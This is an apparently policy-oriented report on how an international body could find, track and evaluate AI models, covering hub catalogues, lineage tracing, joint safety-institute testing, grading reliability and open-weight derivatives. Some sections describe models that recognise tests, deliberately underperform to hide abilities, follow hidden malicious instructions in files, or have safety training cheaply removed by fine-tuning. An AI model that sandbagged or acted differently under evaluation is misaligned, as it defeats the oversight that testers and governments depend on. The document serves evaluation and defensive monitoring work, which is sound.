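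## Finding new models: studies of where and how they are published

None of the proposed international bodies would search for new models, although an ordinary program can list every model on Hugging Face. It is harder to choose which of the thousands of new uploads to test, to work out where an undocumented model came from, and to notice models that are never uploaded to a hub.

### How many models there are

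*Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) reports that Hugging Face hosted more than 300,000 models in August 2023. According to theCUBE Research, it had 2.43 million by January 2026 and 2.96 million by August. That is a net gain of about 2,500 models a day, and daily uploads must be higher because users also delete models. The Decoder's *Hugging Face is growing fast with users creating new AI repositories* reported one new repository every ten seconds, or 8,640 a day, but that figure probably includes datasets and small applications.

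About 85.6% of these models have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, while 1.5% of repositories, or roughly 44,000, account for 99.2% of all downloads.

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) looked more closely at the most popular models. It filtered the hub's records from 1.88 million models down to 851,000, which still covered 97.6% of downloads. From these it took a sample of 2,875 models that made up 49.6% of downloads. Trained annotators recorded each model's size, origin and training data by hand, because the hub's records often lacked them. Hugging Face's spring report (2026) attributes the same 49.6% to the top 200 models. One of the two counts is probably wrong, and the difference matters because a well-funded institute might manage to test 200 models in a year, but not 2,875. The larger count is safer for planning, since the study explains how it built its sample.

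### Reading a hub's catalogue

Hubs publish their catalogues through an API, an interface that lets programs request information. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, used Hugging Face's API to copy the records of all 1.86 million models then on the site. The API returns at most 1,000 models per list, so their program requested one list after another until it reached the end. Each record gives the model's name, uploader, creation date, downloads and tags, which are labels for things like language, licence and parent model. The program then made a separate request for each model's card, the written description on its page. The records took up about 500 megabytes, and the cards brought the total to about ten gigabytes.

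A monitor would repeat the first step every hour or so and compare the new list with the previous one. For each new entry, it would record the files and their fingerprints. It would also have to recheck old entries, because a user can upload new weights to an old repository without changing its creation date. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, already retrieves Hugging Face's models and datasets through the API, so a suitable kind of body already has the basic tool.

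The catalogue often contains little about what a model does. Laufer and colleagues found a card for 67% of models, and the shortest was 11 characters long. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025), published a few months earlier, reports that over 60% of models have no card. The two teams may have counted nearly empty cards differently. Even by Laufer and colleagues' count, about 600,000 models had no description.

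### Tracing descent from what uploaders declare

People who publish a derivative model can name its parent in a "base_model" tag. A program can follow these tags from child to parent to draw a family tree. *The ATOM Report* (2026) uses the tag to find derivatives, as part of a project that tracks about 1,500 models with over three billion downloads in total.

Laufer and colleagues drew such trees for the whole hub. One of them starts with Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM, and contains 146 derivatives over five generations. Granite 3.1 has 18 children, only two of which have children of their own. Some other trees run to nearly 40 generations. A model can also have several parents, because users sometimes merge the weights of different models.

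These trees would save a monitor a great deal of work. If testers found a dangerous ability in Granite 3.1, they would have a list of 146 other models to check and could start with the most popular or the most heavily altered. For the largest families, just keeping the list current takes a lot of work. Hugging Face's summer 2026 report, as quoted by Constellation Research, counts 180 to 210 new derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models a day.

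Most models have no declared parent, however. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) checked 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face and found the tag on 29.6% of them. Only 7.1% named the datasets used in training. Some of the remaining 70% are new models with no parent to declare. But one developer who answered the survey in *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026) wrote that "modern models are rarely built from scratch", which suggests that many of them do have one. In the same survey, only 27.9% of those who publish models and 31.4% of those who use them said they had ever managed to trace the descent of a model they wanted to reuse.

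Uploaders also have little reason to be careful. Laufer and colleagues examined about 320,000 links between parent and child models and found that the licence changed in 15% of them, usually to a more permissive one and sometimes in apparent breach of the parent's terms. A parent's model card is also, on average, about twice as long as its child's. A hub could help by requiring every uploader to fill in the parent field, but someone with a reason to hide a model's origin would leave it blank or lie.

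### Testing descent when nothing is declared

A model's weights can show which model it was derived from. Further training usually changes each weight only slightly, so a derivative's weights stay close to the original's. Two models trained separately from random starting values have very different weights, even if their design is identical.

Testers can begin with the configuration file, which records the number and size of the model's layers, and rule out known models with a different layout. They then compare the new model's weights with those of each remaining candidate, layer by layer. A very small average difference suggests common descent. Testers can't tell from it which model came first, and upload dates can mislead. Laufer and colleagues cite research in which models with larger weights tended to sit nearer the root of the family tree, which gives testers another clue.

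*Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) used two properties of weights to reconstruct a graph of more than 500 models without relying on declared links. It also reconstructed a graph of models in real use. This shows that the method works, but Hugging Face now holds about 6,000 times as many models as the first graph. Comparing every pair would take more than four trillion comparisons, so a monitor would have to compare new uploads with a few hundred well-known parents instead. With 300 parents and 2,500 new models a day, that would still require 750,000 comparisons daily. If one in a thousand were wrong, staff would have about 750 false results to sort out each day.

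Some forms of descent are hard to detect from the weights. A developer can train a new model on another model's answers, which passes on abilities without copying any weights. An uploader can also reorder the units inside each layer. The model behaves exactly as before, but a simple comparison of the weights fails unless the tester first works out which units correspond.

If a company offers a model only as a service, testers have to compare its outputs with those of the suspected parent model. They can send both models the same few hundred prompts, repeat each prompt many times, and compare how often particular answers and mistakes appear. This gives weaker evidence than comparing weights, because models trained on similar data make similar mistakes, and a hidden instruction from the company can change a model's style completely. A match is a good reason to ask the company questions, but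 not to accuse it in public.

### What labels revealed about deepfake models

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), a study at the Oxford Internet Institute, shows how much a monitor can learn without running any models. The researchers looked for image models that generate pictures of real, identifiable people, mainly on Civitai, an image-model hub where uploaders can tag a model "Celebrity". Through Civitai's API they found 34,439 models with this tag, which had 14.9 million downloads in total. The first appeared in November 2022, and uploaders added almost 2,400 in December 2024 alone.

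Hawkins and colleagues also examined 15,349 variants of two popular image models, Stable Diffusion and Flux, from Civitai and Hugging Face, leaving out those with very few downloads. They read every name and description to judge whether the uploader intended the model for deepfakes. They identified about 2,080 such models, 96% of which depicted women. Most deepfake models are small add-on files that adjust a larger model. According to online guides, a user can make one from 20 pictures in about 15 minutes on a consumer graphics card.

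Hawkins and colleagues generated no images, for ethical reasons, so they could not measure the error rate of their count. Some models may not work as described, and the researchers may have missed others with innocuous names. They suspect that uploaders disguised sexual purposes to stay within the hubs' rules. Only 0.2% of the "Celebrity" models were tagged "nude", but 14.5% were tagged "sexy".

The search worked because the uploaders wanted strangers to find their models. Someone who removes a language model's refusals and hopes for an audience probably wants this too, so a search for words such as "uncensored" should find many of these derivatives with little effort. It would miss a model that its maker shares with a few associates under an inconspicuous name. Uploaders would also change their wording once they learned that a monitor was searching for it.

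Of the deepfake models that Hawkins and colleagues labelled, 197 were on Hugging Face and 1,884 were on Civitai. Monitoring only Hugging Face, the largest hub, would have missed most of them, though the study used different filters for the two hubs.

### Noticing changes in closed services

Developers announce most new closed models, and a program can check their public lists of model names every day. Unannounced changes are harder to find. Every week, a monitor would send the same secret set of requests to the service and record how often the model answers correctly and how often it refuses. If the results changed by more than chance could explain, the monitor would run the set again. If the difference persisted, it would treat the service as a new model and order a new evaluation.

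The monitor needs more requests to detect a smaller change. Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests, and the monitor wants an 80% chance of noticing a drop while accepting a false alarm in 5% of comparisons. It needs about 20 requests per test to notice a drop to 50%, but almost 700 to notice a drop to 85%. If it tests 50 services every week, a 5% rate produces 130 false alarms a year, so it needs to repeat a test before it acts.

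Repeated querying can show that something changed, but not what. The developer may have replaced the model, adjusted a filter or rewritten the hidden instructions. It may also serve different versions to different customers, so the monitor should use several accounts in different countries. These should be ordinary accounts, which make it harder for the developer to recognise the tests and treat them differently. Requiring developers to announce every change would take less work, and the monitor could then use its queries mainly to check compliance.

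### Asking developers to declare their models

Governments can require developers to report models instead of searching for them. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes national registries with compatible formats. Developers would have to register a frontier model before releasing it and state its size, training data, computing power and test results, among other things. They would confirm or update the entry twice a year. Companies that wanted to use a frontier model would have to check that it was registered, and developers that failed to comply would pay a percentage of their annual turnover.

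McKernon and colleagues wanted to keep the burden low, so they set the registration threshold above the models of 2024 and let developers maintain full details for only the most capable models in a family. Such a register would suit large companies but reveal little about derivatives. Fines set as a percentage of turnover would also not deter hobbyists, who have no turnover. The rule for users is more promising because banks and hospitals would probably obey it and developers want them as customers, though criminals would not check the register.

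The European Union already has a narrower duty of this kind. Under the AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold of 10²⁵ training operations, or of learning that it will. Since developers plan large training runs in advance, the notice can arrive before the model is finished, and so before any search of a hub could find it. But the duty doesn't cover capable models that took less computation, such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which fell just short, or nearly all derivatives. The Commission's 2025 guidelines generally treat someone who modifies a model as the provider of a new one only if the modification took more than a third of the original's training computation.

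California's SB 53 uses a threshold ten times higher, 10²⁶ operations, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026). The study covers the EU and 19 other jurisdictions without a frontier developer. Only 22% of the provisions it found on risk assessment, evaluation, prohibited uses and incident reporting were in binding law. Most of these governments could therefore invite a foreign developer to register a model but would need new legislation to require it.

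China requires companies to file public generative AI services with the authorities if the services could influence public opinion, and to carry out a security assessment. Regulators publish lists of the services that have completed this process. The underlying 2023 rules apply to both open and closed models, but Özcan and colleagues point out that the rules deal mainly with content control, intellectual property and users' rights. The lists can help a foreign monitor discover that a service exists, but they give little information about whether its model can write attack code. Because the duty applies to services offered in China, someone who only uploads weights to a foreign hub may not need to file.

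Declarations are more useful when combined with searches. A monitor could estimate the training computation of each large model on the hubs from its size and the reported amount of training data, then look for undeclared models above a legal threshold. Regulators could then ask the developer of each one why it was not declared.

### Models outside the main hubs

Hugging Face is only one place to publish weights. Alibaba's ModelScope serves many Chinese developers, and companies can also offer files on their own websites. If another hub has a public catalogue, monitoring it takes more programming but no new method. The monitor can easily recognise exact copies across hubs by their fingerprints, so it would not test the same file twice.

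Direct file sharing is a bigger problem. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and gave the weights only to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted a link on the forum 4chan that made the files available to anyone. The link was to a torrent, which lets people download pieces of a file from each other's computers instead of from a central server. No hub had to host the weights, so no single company could cut off access to them.

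A program that read only hub catalogues would have missed the leak at first. People noticed it quickly because it happened on a public forum, so a monitor should also follow forums and sites that list torrents. Each torrent has an identifying code, which would let the monitor see roughly how many computers were sharing the files. None of this would reveal private transfers. Hawkins and colleagues likewise note that their count excludes deepfake models shared in closed groups. To learn of such models, a monitor would depend on informants, police investigations and security companies that find a model on a criminal's computer.

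### Sorting the uploads

Finding a model is of little use if nobody has time to examine it. Suppose a hub receives 1,000 uploads a day and one in 10,000 is dangerous, an average of one dangerous model every ten days. Suppose also that a screening test catches 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. These numbers are invented, but a test this accurate would be very good. The table shows the expected results over ten days.

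| | Dangerous models | Harmless models | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uploaded | 1 | 9,999 | – |
| Flagged by the first test | 0.9 | about 100 | 1 in 112 |
| Flagged by both tests | 0.81 | about 1 | 45% |

After the first test, only about one alarm in 112 is real, because the 1% of harmless uploads it wrongly flags far outnumber the dangerous ones. A second test with the same error rates removes 99% of these false alarms and raises the share of real alarms to about 45%. However, the two tests together catch 81% of dangerous models, down from 90% with the first test alone.

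This improvement requires the tests to make independent errors, so that a harmless model wrongly flagged by the first test is no more likely than any other harmless model to be flagged by the second. Two tests that both react to medical vocabulary, for instance, would flag the same harmless medical models. If the second test flagged half of the first one's false alarms, only about one alarm in 63 would be real. Very different tests would work better, such as a check of the model's description and ancestry followed by a short set of tasks for the model to carry out.

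The first test alone would produce about ten alarms a day. If each took two hours to check, the monitor would need about four full-time analysts. They would see more than a hundred false alarms for every real one and might start to dismiss them all. If every alarm instead went straight to a full evaluation lasting three weeks, as in the earlier router example, about 210 evaluations would be under way at any time, which would be unworkable. Adding the second test would reduce that number to about four. At Hugging Face's actual growth of 2,500 models a day, these workloads would all be two and a half times as large.

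The monitor can also improve its results by screening fewer models. Suppose it screens only uploads that are large or derived from a capable model, and that these make up 5% of all uploads but include 80% of the dangerous ones. About one in eight alarms from a single test would then be real. The monitor would catch 72% of all dangerous models, with about one-twentieth as many alarms as if it screened every upload.

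Popularity is a worse way to choose models. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's summer report, notes that none of the 25 most downloaded models dates from 2026 and that 13 date from 2022. Models with over 100 billion parameters account for 1% of all-time downloads. A monitor that started at the top of the download list would spend its time on old, small models. It would also get to new models late, since Hugging Face's spring report found that interest in a model tends to peak almost immediately after release.

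Popularity is still useful for deciding which suspicious models to test first, because a dangerous model with many users can do more harm. *Learning From the Best* (2026) trained programs on data about 66,909 Hugging Face models to predict which would become popular, using 31 features of their documentation, files and technical design. A monitor could try a similar prediction on the day of upload instead of waiting for download counts, but this would not help against a small group that needs only one copy of a dangerous model.

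Whatever filter the monitor uses, its staff will find it hard to learn which dangerous models the filter misses. In the example, one in 47,500 skipped uploads is dangerous, so a random sample of 1,000 each year would have only about a 2% chance of including a dangerous one. Staff would do better to focus these checks on borderline cases, such as small derivatives of capable models, and to give outside researchers an easy way to report models the filter skipped.

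## Standard tests: what joint testing exercises found

Models that screening picks out go on to a full evaluation. For several countries to rely on the result, testers in different places need to get similar results for the same model. Government institutes tried to do this in three joint exercises in 2024 and 2025, and small differences in method often changed the scores by several percentage points.

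### A test from start to finish

Testers first choose a danger, because each one needs a different kind of task. For cyber attacks, they often use capture-the-flag tasks, in which the model must break into a practice computer and retrieve a hidden line of text. For biological and chemical weapons, they ask expert-written questions or compare how well people do a harmless stand-in task with and without the model's help. For loss of control, they put the model in a simulated workplace and record whether it works around the limits in its instructions. To measure compliance, they send harmful requests and count how many the model fulfils.

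They then define the ability narrowly enough to write tasks for it, such as "exploits a known type of flaw in a small web server" rather than "helps with hacking". The tasks should vary, since a quirk they all share could raise or lower the whole score. The harness runs the tasks on an isolated computer and stops the model at a limit, usually a number of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write).

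The next step, elicitation, risks tuning the set-up to particular questions. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a best-practice guide for outside testers, therefore divides the questions into groups. Testers explore with two to five questions, tune on 70–80%, and use the remaining 20–30% only for the final score. The guide offers these shares as a rule of thumb, but they work badly for small tests. Cybench, a public set of 40 hacking tasks, would have only 8 to 12 left for the final score.

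Scoring is easy when a program can check for the hidden text. For open-ended answers, testers often use a second language model as a grader and check a sample of its grades against human grades. They also have to decide how to count repeated attempts. If a model has a 30% chance of success on each attempt, its average score is 30%, but its chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts is 97%. The second figure is more relevant if an attacker can keep trying without being noticed.

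Finally, testers need a baseline for the score, because 10% may be strong or poor depending on how hard the tasks are. They can give the same tasks to human professionals, or to an older model whose effects they already know. If a model that has been free to download for a year scores just as well, the new one probably adds little danger.

### Three institutes test one model

The network now called NAAIMES ran its first exercise between October and November 2024. The US, UK and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, on school mathematics problems and reading comprehension. The US institute also tested it on questions in fourteen languages. The three institutes chose easy public tests because they wanted to compare their methods.

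Teams from Singapore, the UK and the US all gave the model eight worked examples before each mathematics problem, yet its scores differed by more than 5 points (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). The teams compared their code and records and found two causes in the software around the model. Their programs extracted the final answer from the model's text in different ways, and they allowed it different lengths of reasoning. After the correction, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the UK's 94.8% and the US's 96.4%.

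Scores on the reading test varied more, this time because the teams deliberately tested the model differently. The UK and Singapore used basic instructions and scored 73.3 and 77.5 out of 100. The US team told the model to reason step by step, spent longer improving its instructions and scored 82.7. Each score is a fair measure of something slightly different. When testing for danger, the highest score usually matters most, because an attacker will also improve the instructions. But if governments had agreed to act at a score of 80, only the US team's result would have triggered action.

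### Ten languages and a lenient grader

Singapore, Japan and the UK led the second exercise, and Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea also took part. Its results were published for the Paris summit in February 2025. A country can contribute without a large institute. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, lists five organisations whose researchers supplied technical expertise, including one university institute.

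The main part tested whether safeguards that work in English also work in nine other languages, including French and Telugu. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, with over 6,000 newly translated prompts on crime, privacy, intellectual property and attempts to get round safeguards. A language model graded the responses, then people who knew each language graded them again.

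Human evaluators judged 85.1% of one model's responses acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Acceptable responses were slightly less common in most other languages than in English. The safeguards were weakest against prompts written to get round them, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one model responded acceptably to only about half of these. On privacy, though, English trailed the best other language by about 8 points for one model and 14 for the other.

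The automatic grader's ratings differed from the human annotators' on 18.9% of the Japanese responses, 15.0% of the Telugu ones and 10.6% of the Mandarin ones. In the most common type of disagreement, the model opened with a warning but then gave harmful information, and the grader treated the warning as sufficient. In one case, a user had a named man's hair and asked whether it could be used for a DNA test. The model explained what the test required and recommended legal advice. The grader rated this acceptable, but the human annotator thought it encouraged the user.

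Translation caused errors that graders could not correct. One Cantonese prompt was meant to test whether a model would respect the copyright on a work by T. S. Eliot. The Canadian annotators pointed out that his copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so the supposedly harmful request was lawful there. An international monitor would have to decide which country's law its tests follow, or test only for dangers that nearly every country recognises.

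Vij and colleagues based their results on one run per language, after trial runs in a few languages gave consistent totals. Most languages had few annotators. The figures are better evidence about grading than about the two models.

### Agents, fraud and hacking

The third exercise, from July 2025, tested agents, which are models that use tools to carry out a task over many steps. The UK and Singapore led its two parts. The United States, which had tested in the first exercise and helped analyse the second, was not listed as a participant.

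*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports how two agents performed on Singapore's tests for fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which had 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly malicious. Others were innocent, but were easy to carry out unsafely or required the agent to read a file or web page containing a hidden malicious instruction. The larger, closed model passed 46% of tasks on average and the smaller, open-weight one 23%. The best results in the earlier exercise on conversation were about 99%.

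Those pass rates understate how safe the agents were, because agents also failed if they refused an innocent task or, in some tasks, couldn't use the tools. In English, the agents failed to carry out about 30% of the innocent tasks. A monitor's threat reports should list these failures separately from dangerous behavior, because the overall pass rate combines them.

Grading became harder too. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* found that two grader models disagreed with human annotators on about 23% and 28% of runs on average, and one of them disagreed on 41% in the worst language. The graders were usually more lenient than the annotators. They sometimes passed an agent that had started on a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question, which the annotators counted as partial compliance. In Mandarin, though, both graders were stricter than the annotators.

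To test hacking ability, the UK, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran two open-weight models on Cybench and on Intercode, an easier set of 79 tasks. They gave each model ten attempts at every task, then changed one setting at a time.

| What the testers changed | What happened |
|---|---|
| Instructions to the agent | On Intercode, average success fell from 67.5% to about 62% for one model and from 56.5% to between 51% and 56% for the other; a statistical model of all the runs found no significant effect |
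| Token limit, from 2.5 to 5 million | Almost no additional successes |
| Temperature, the setting for randomness | One of the two models did worse at high values; the other hardly changed |
| Removal of one tool | Slightly fewer successes; without the Python tool, token use on Intercode rose 13-fold for one model and 120-fold for the other |

Most settings therefore mattered less than they had in 2024. The choice of test mattered far more, since the model that solved 67.5% of Intercode solved only about 10% of Cybench. Settings are still worth checking, because a stronger model might make good use of the extra tokens. Trying a few settings on a handful of tasks takes little effort, and UK AISI recommends doing so before each full evaluation.

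The testers also found faults in the tests. In one Intercode task, the instructions referred to a file as "encrypt.txt" when it was actually "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Another task needed a file from the internet that the practice computer couldn't reach. A keyword search found signs of such faults in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. A stronger model could have worked around many of them, but the published success rates are probably too low. For a monitor, a score that is too low is worse than one that is too high, because it can make a dangerous model look safe.

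### How many attempts are enough

If one model breaks into a practice computer in 3 of 10 attempts and another in 6 of 10, there are too few attempts to establish that the second is more dangerous, even though it succeeded twice as often.

Fisher's exact test shows why. It assumes that the models are equally able, so that the 9 successes fell among the 20 attempts by chance. There are 167,960 ways to choose which 9 attempts succeed, and in 62,120 of them the models' totals differ by at least three, as they do here. Two equally able models would therefore produce a gap at least this large about 37% of the time, and researchers usually want this probability to be below 5%.

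With 9 successes in 30 attempts against 18 in 30, the success rates are still 30% and 60%, but the probability of a gap at least this large arising by chance falls to about 0.04. Testers who want an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 30% and 60% need between 40 and 50 attempts per model. Detecting rare behaviour takes more attempts. A model that does something dangerous in one attempt out of four, on average, has about a 6% chance of not doing it in ten attempts.

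Running tasks only once was a weakness of the exercises. On Intercode, each model solved about half of the tasks on some attempts but not others, so one attempt is weak evidence of whether a model can solve such a task. In the fraud and leakage tests, which ran each task once, a pass rate of 46% on 156 tasks has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. The pass rate was about 40% in English and roughly 35% overall, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

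Repeating the same tasks solves only part of the problem. Guidance from NIST, the US standards agency that includes CAISI, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its expected accuracy on similar questions (Jamison, 2026, *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations*). If testers ran Cybench's 40 tasks a thousand times, they would know almost exactly how well a model does on those tasks. They would need more tasks to learn how well it does at hacking in general, which they would still know much less about.

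### What the institutes agreed on in July 2026

NAAIMES finished its best-practice guide in time for a July 2026 meeting in Seoul. The ten members of NAAIMES are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US; China is not a member.

Much of the guide addresses problems that arose in the exercises. It advises testers to decide what they are measuring before they start, use the same scoring rules for every model, and check automatic graders against people. It also recommends beginning with small runs to catch faults, keeping complete records of what the model received and produced, and publishing the uncertainty of every score. NAAIMES warns that companies hosting the same open-weight model may run it in compressed form or with other settings that weaken it. It advises testers to compare early results with published ones and investigate large differences.

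This would have prevented the mathematics mix-up of 2024. But the guide covers only existing automated tests, mainly of ability. It leaves out tests of safeguards, agents, a model's tendency to behave in certain ways, and how much a model helps people, which make up most of what a monitor of dangerous models would need. It also doesn't cover how to interpret results, so two institutes could follow every step, agree on a score and still disagree about whether the model is dangerous.

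The guide leaves open some questions for testers with little money, such as which steps to prioritize and whether cheaper versions of a test are good practice. France's institute suggests starting from the decision the test will inform and running light tests before deeper ones, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Singapore's institute has taken up another open question: how to test a complete product instead of the model inside it. The network plans to work on agents next.

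### Public questions or secret ones

Publishing a test lets anyone check the questions, repeat the runs and find mistakes like the misnamed file. It also puts the questions on the internet, where developers collect training data. A model that has seen the questions, or many like them, may score well without having the ability being tested. Developers can train on such questions on purpose or without knowing it, and outsiders can rarely tell which. An agent with internet access may also look up the answers.

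Secrecy avoids this, but the public then has to trust the tester. That is a serious drawback for a body whose findings could damage a company or a country's exports. Laboratories in countries outside the body could not repeat its tests to check them for bias.

The test questions for some dangers are themselves sensitive. According to ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's institute wants testers to publish enough for others to understand and trust a result, but to withhold biological, chemical and hacking datasets and successful methods of bypassing safeguards. NIST already keeps some tests private. In July 2026 it opened a platform that grades models on data unavailable elsewhere (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). The platform's first subjects are quantum science, genomics and public safety (Bennet, 2026, *NIST Launches New Testbed Program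 to Evaluate AI Model Performance*).

Several institutes could share custody of a secret test in different ways.

| Arrangement | Who sees the questions | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One institute keeps the test and runs it for everyone | That institute | The others have to trust its scores |
| The owner lends the test to another institute | Both institutes | Every loan adds a chance of a leak |
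| Each institute writes and runs its own part | Each sees only its own part | The parts may differ in difficulty |
| Software runs the test without showing either side the other's material | The owner | The developer has to cooperate |
| The owner publishes old questions and replaces them | Eventually everyone | Experts must keep writing new ones |

Lending a test to another country has worked at least once. In the second joint exercise, the UK ran a hacking test that France had developed for internal use, with 13,000 prompts and ten attempts at each, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). In March 2026, CAISI began working with OpenMined, a non-profit organisation, on ways to evaluate models while keeping data confidential, according to Edwards's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements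 With 3 Companies* (2026).

An international monitor would probably do best to divide the test among institutes, so that no single government could leak or secretly rewrite all of it, and to publish old questions. Each institute could publish a digital fingerprint of its questions before testing starts and release the questions a year or two later, so that anyone could confirm they hadn't been changed.

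Closed models pose a further difficulty because testers have to send their questions to the developer's servers. The developer could recognise the tester's account, store the questions and train the next version of the model on them. A contract can forbid this, but the tester can't easily check that the developer complies. Open-weight models avoid the problem because testers can run them on a computer with no outside connection.

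### Models that recognise a test

Some models behave differently when they recognise a test. In the English runs of the third joint exercise, one agent's written output showed that it had noticed the test at least twice in 156 tasks, and the other's at least five times. Even if noticing had reversed the result in all of those runs, the pass rates would have changed by only about 1 and 3 percentage points. The true effect could be much larger, because a model can notice a test without writing that it has. NAAIMES treats measuring this silent recognition as an unsolved research problem.

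A model that suspects it is being tested could also look more or less dangerous than it is. One agent invented a false identity, used it in an application for a US social security number, and added that people should use such simulations responsibly. If it complied because it thought nothing was real, the test made it look more dangerous than it is. A model that refuses only when it suspects a test, or that hides an ability, would look safer than it is.

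In December 2025, AISI compared ten methods for detecting models that hide their abilities. One team prepared several models, training some to do badly on purpose, and a second team tried to identify those models but could not do so reliably. Methods that relied on the models' answers failed when a model imitated a weaker one well, and methods that examined models' internal activity raised false alarms. Further training on the task restored the hidden performance, but it sometimes improved honest models too, so an improvement did not prove deception. AISI still recommended such training to measure a model's full ability. Testers can apply it to any open-weight model, but they need the developer's help for a closed one.

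### What testers can reach, and the risks of reaching more

Testers usually distinguish three levels of access. With black-box access, they can only send requests and read replies. Grey-box access adds some internal data, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. White-box access covers the model's weights, design, training data and development records.

A monitor can freely download an open-weight model's weights and design, though seldom its training data. It can switch off the safeguards to measure the model's abilities, but this raises the separate problem of altered copies. For a closed model, the monitor starts with the public product. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) finds that most outside assessments have no further access. Companies that grant more access usually do so under individual contracts, and can influence the timing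 and scope of the tests and what the tester publishes.

Governments can get more access to closed models. CAISI's agreements allow tests on classified systems. By May 2026 it had completed over 40 evaluations, some of them of unreleased models, and developers often supplied versions with reduced or no safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. CAISI can therefore find out whether a closed model is unable to do something or merely refuses, but other countries may never see the results.

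Wider access has its own dangers. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a study from the London defence institute RUSI, identify seven:

- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its abilities by someone with access
- tampering with the model
- ways round its safeguards
- accidental exposure of confidential material
- stolen login details
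- access that continues after the evaluation should have ended

Any of these could give an attacker a dangerous tool. Google supported the study, and developers have a reason to stress such risks, but the 39 experts consulted also included testers and people from government and civil society. The study covers private testers of closed models, so it doesn't settle how much access an intergovernmental body should have.

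Hurel and colleagues propose precautions such as giving testers only the access they need, and only for a limited time. Time limits conflict with the need to repeat tests when a model changes. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and want continuous automated checks alongside occasional deep ones. A monitor with thirty member states would also have thirty sets of staff and passwords to protect. It could reduce this risk by having a small joint team work on the developer's premises and send members only the results.

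Even when a model is open-weight and theft is no longer a concern, the monitor needs to protect its test records, because a complete log of a successful hacking test contains a working attack.

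## Modified copies: what experiments say about testing open weights

An evaluation of an open-weight model covers only the files its developer published, and its derivatives may behave quite differently. Several research groups have altered models to measure how large the difference can be. Their results suggest that a monitor doesn't need to evaluate every derivative in full if it tests a deliberately worsened version of each capable base model, the model the derivatives were made from.

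### How derivatives differ from the tested model

Some modified copies of a model answer requests that the original refuses. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a preprint on access rules, lists several experiments in making such copies. One team undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an older Meta model, for less than $200 of computing power, and another team needed only about a hundred training examples for a similar result. Newer defences have helped little. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that dozens of training steps (each a single adjustment of the weights) still undo the best ordinary safety training. In a talk, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper put the number of models with deliberately removed safeguards at 7,000.

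Other derivatives can do things the original cannot, because someone has trained them further on a specialised subject. These are the harder problem for testers, who can switch off a model's refusals to see what it can already do, but not what it could still learn.

Both problems probably grow with the size of the model. *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes tests of Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 405 billion weights, before and after their safeguards were removed. Removing the safeguards increased dangerous ability more in larger models, probably because a small model has little dangerous knowledge to reveal once it stops refusing. A test that counts refusals is therefore most misleading for the large models that a monitor cares about most.

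Closed models can have altered versions too, since some developers let customers train a model further on the company's servers. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025) lists such services for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5, and researchers have used such a service to remove a closed model's safeguards. The problem is smaller than with open models because the developer can inspect the training data and shut down the customer's version, but a test of the standard version still doesn't cover the altered ones.

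### What developers test before they publish

Few developers have adapted their evaluations to any of this. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, a review for the US research institute RAND, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) examined how developers evaluated 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. They compared this practice with four approaches they propose for the particular risks of open weights (PE1 to PE4). One family fulfilled all four, and most fulfilled none. Paskov and colleagues conclude that existing practice, developed mostly around closed models, fails to account for these risks.

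Casper and colleagues found that the technical reports for most leading open-weight models contain no tests of altered versions. They knew of only one such model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, for which the developer had reported the results of hostile further training before release. Their count covers only one kind of test, so it can't replace RAND's broader count, but it points to the same neglect.

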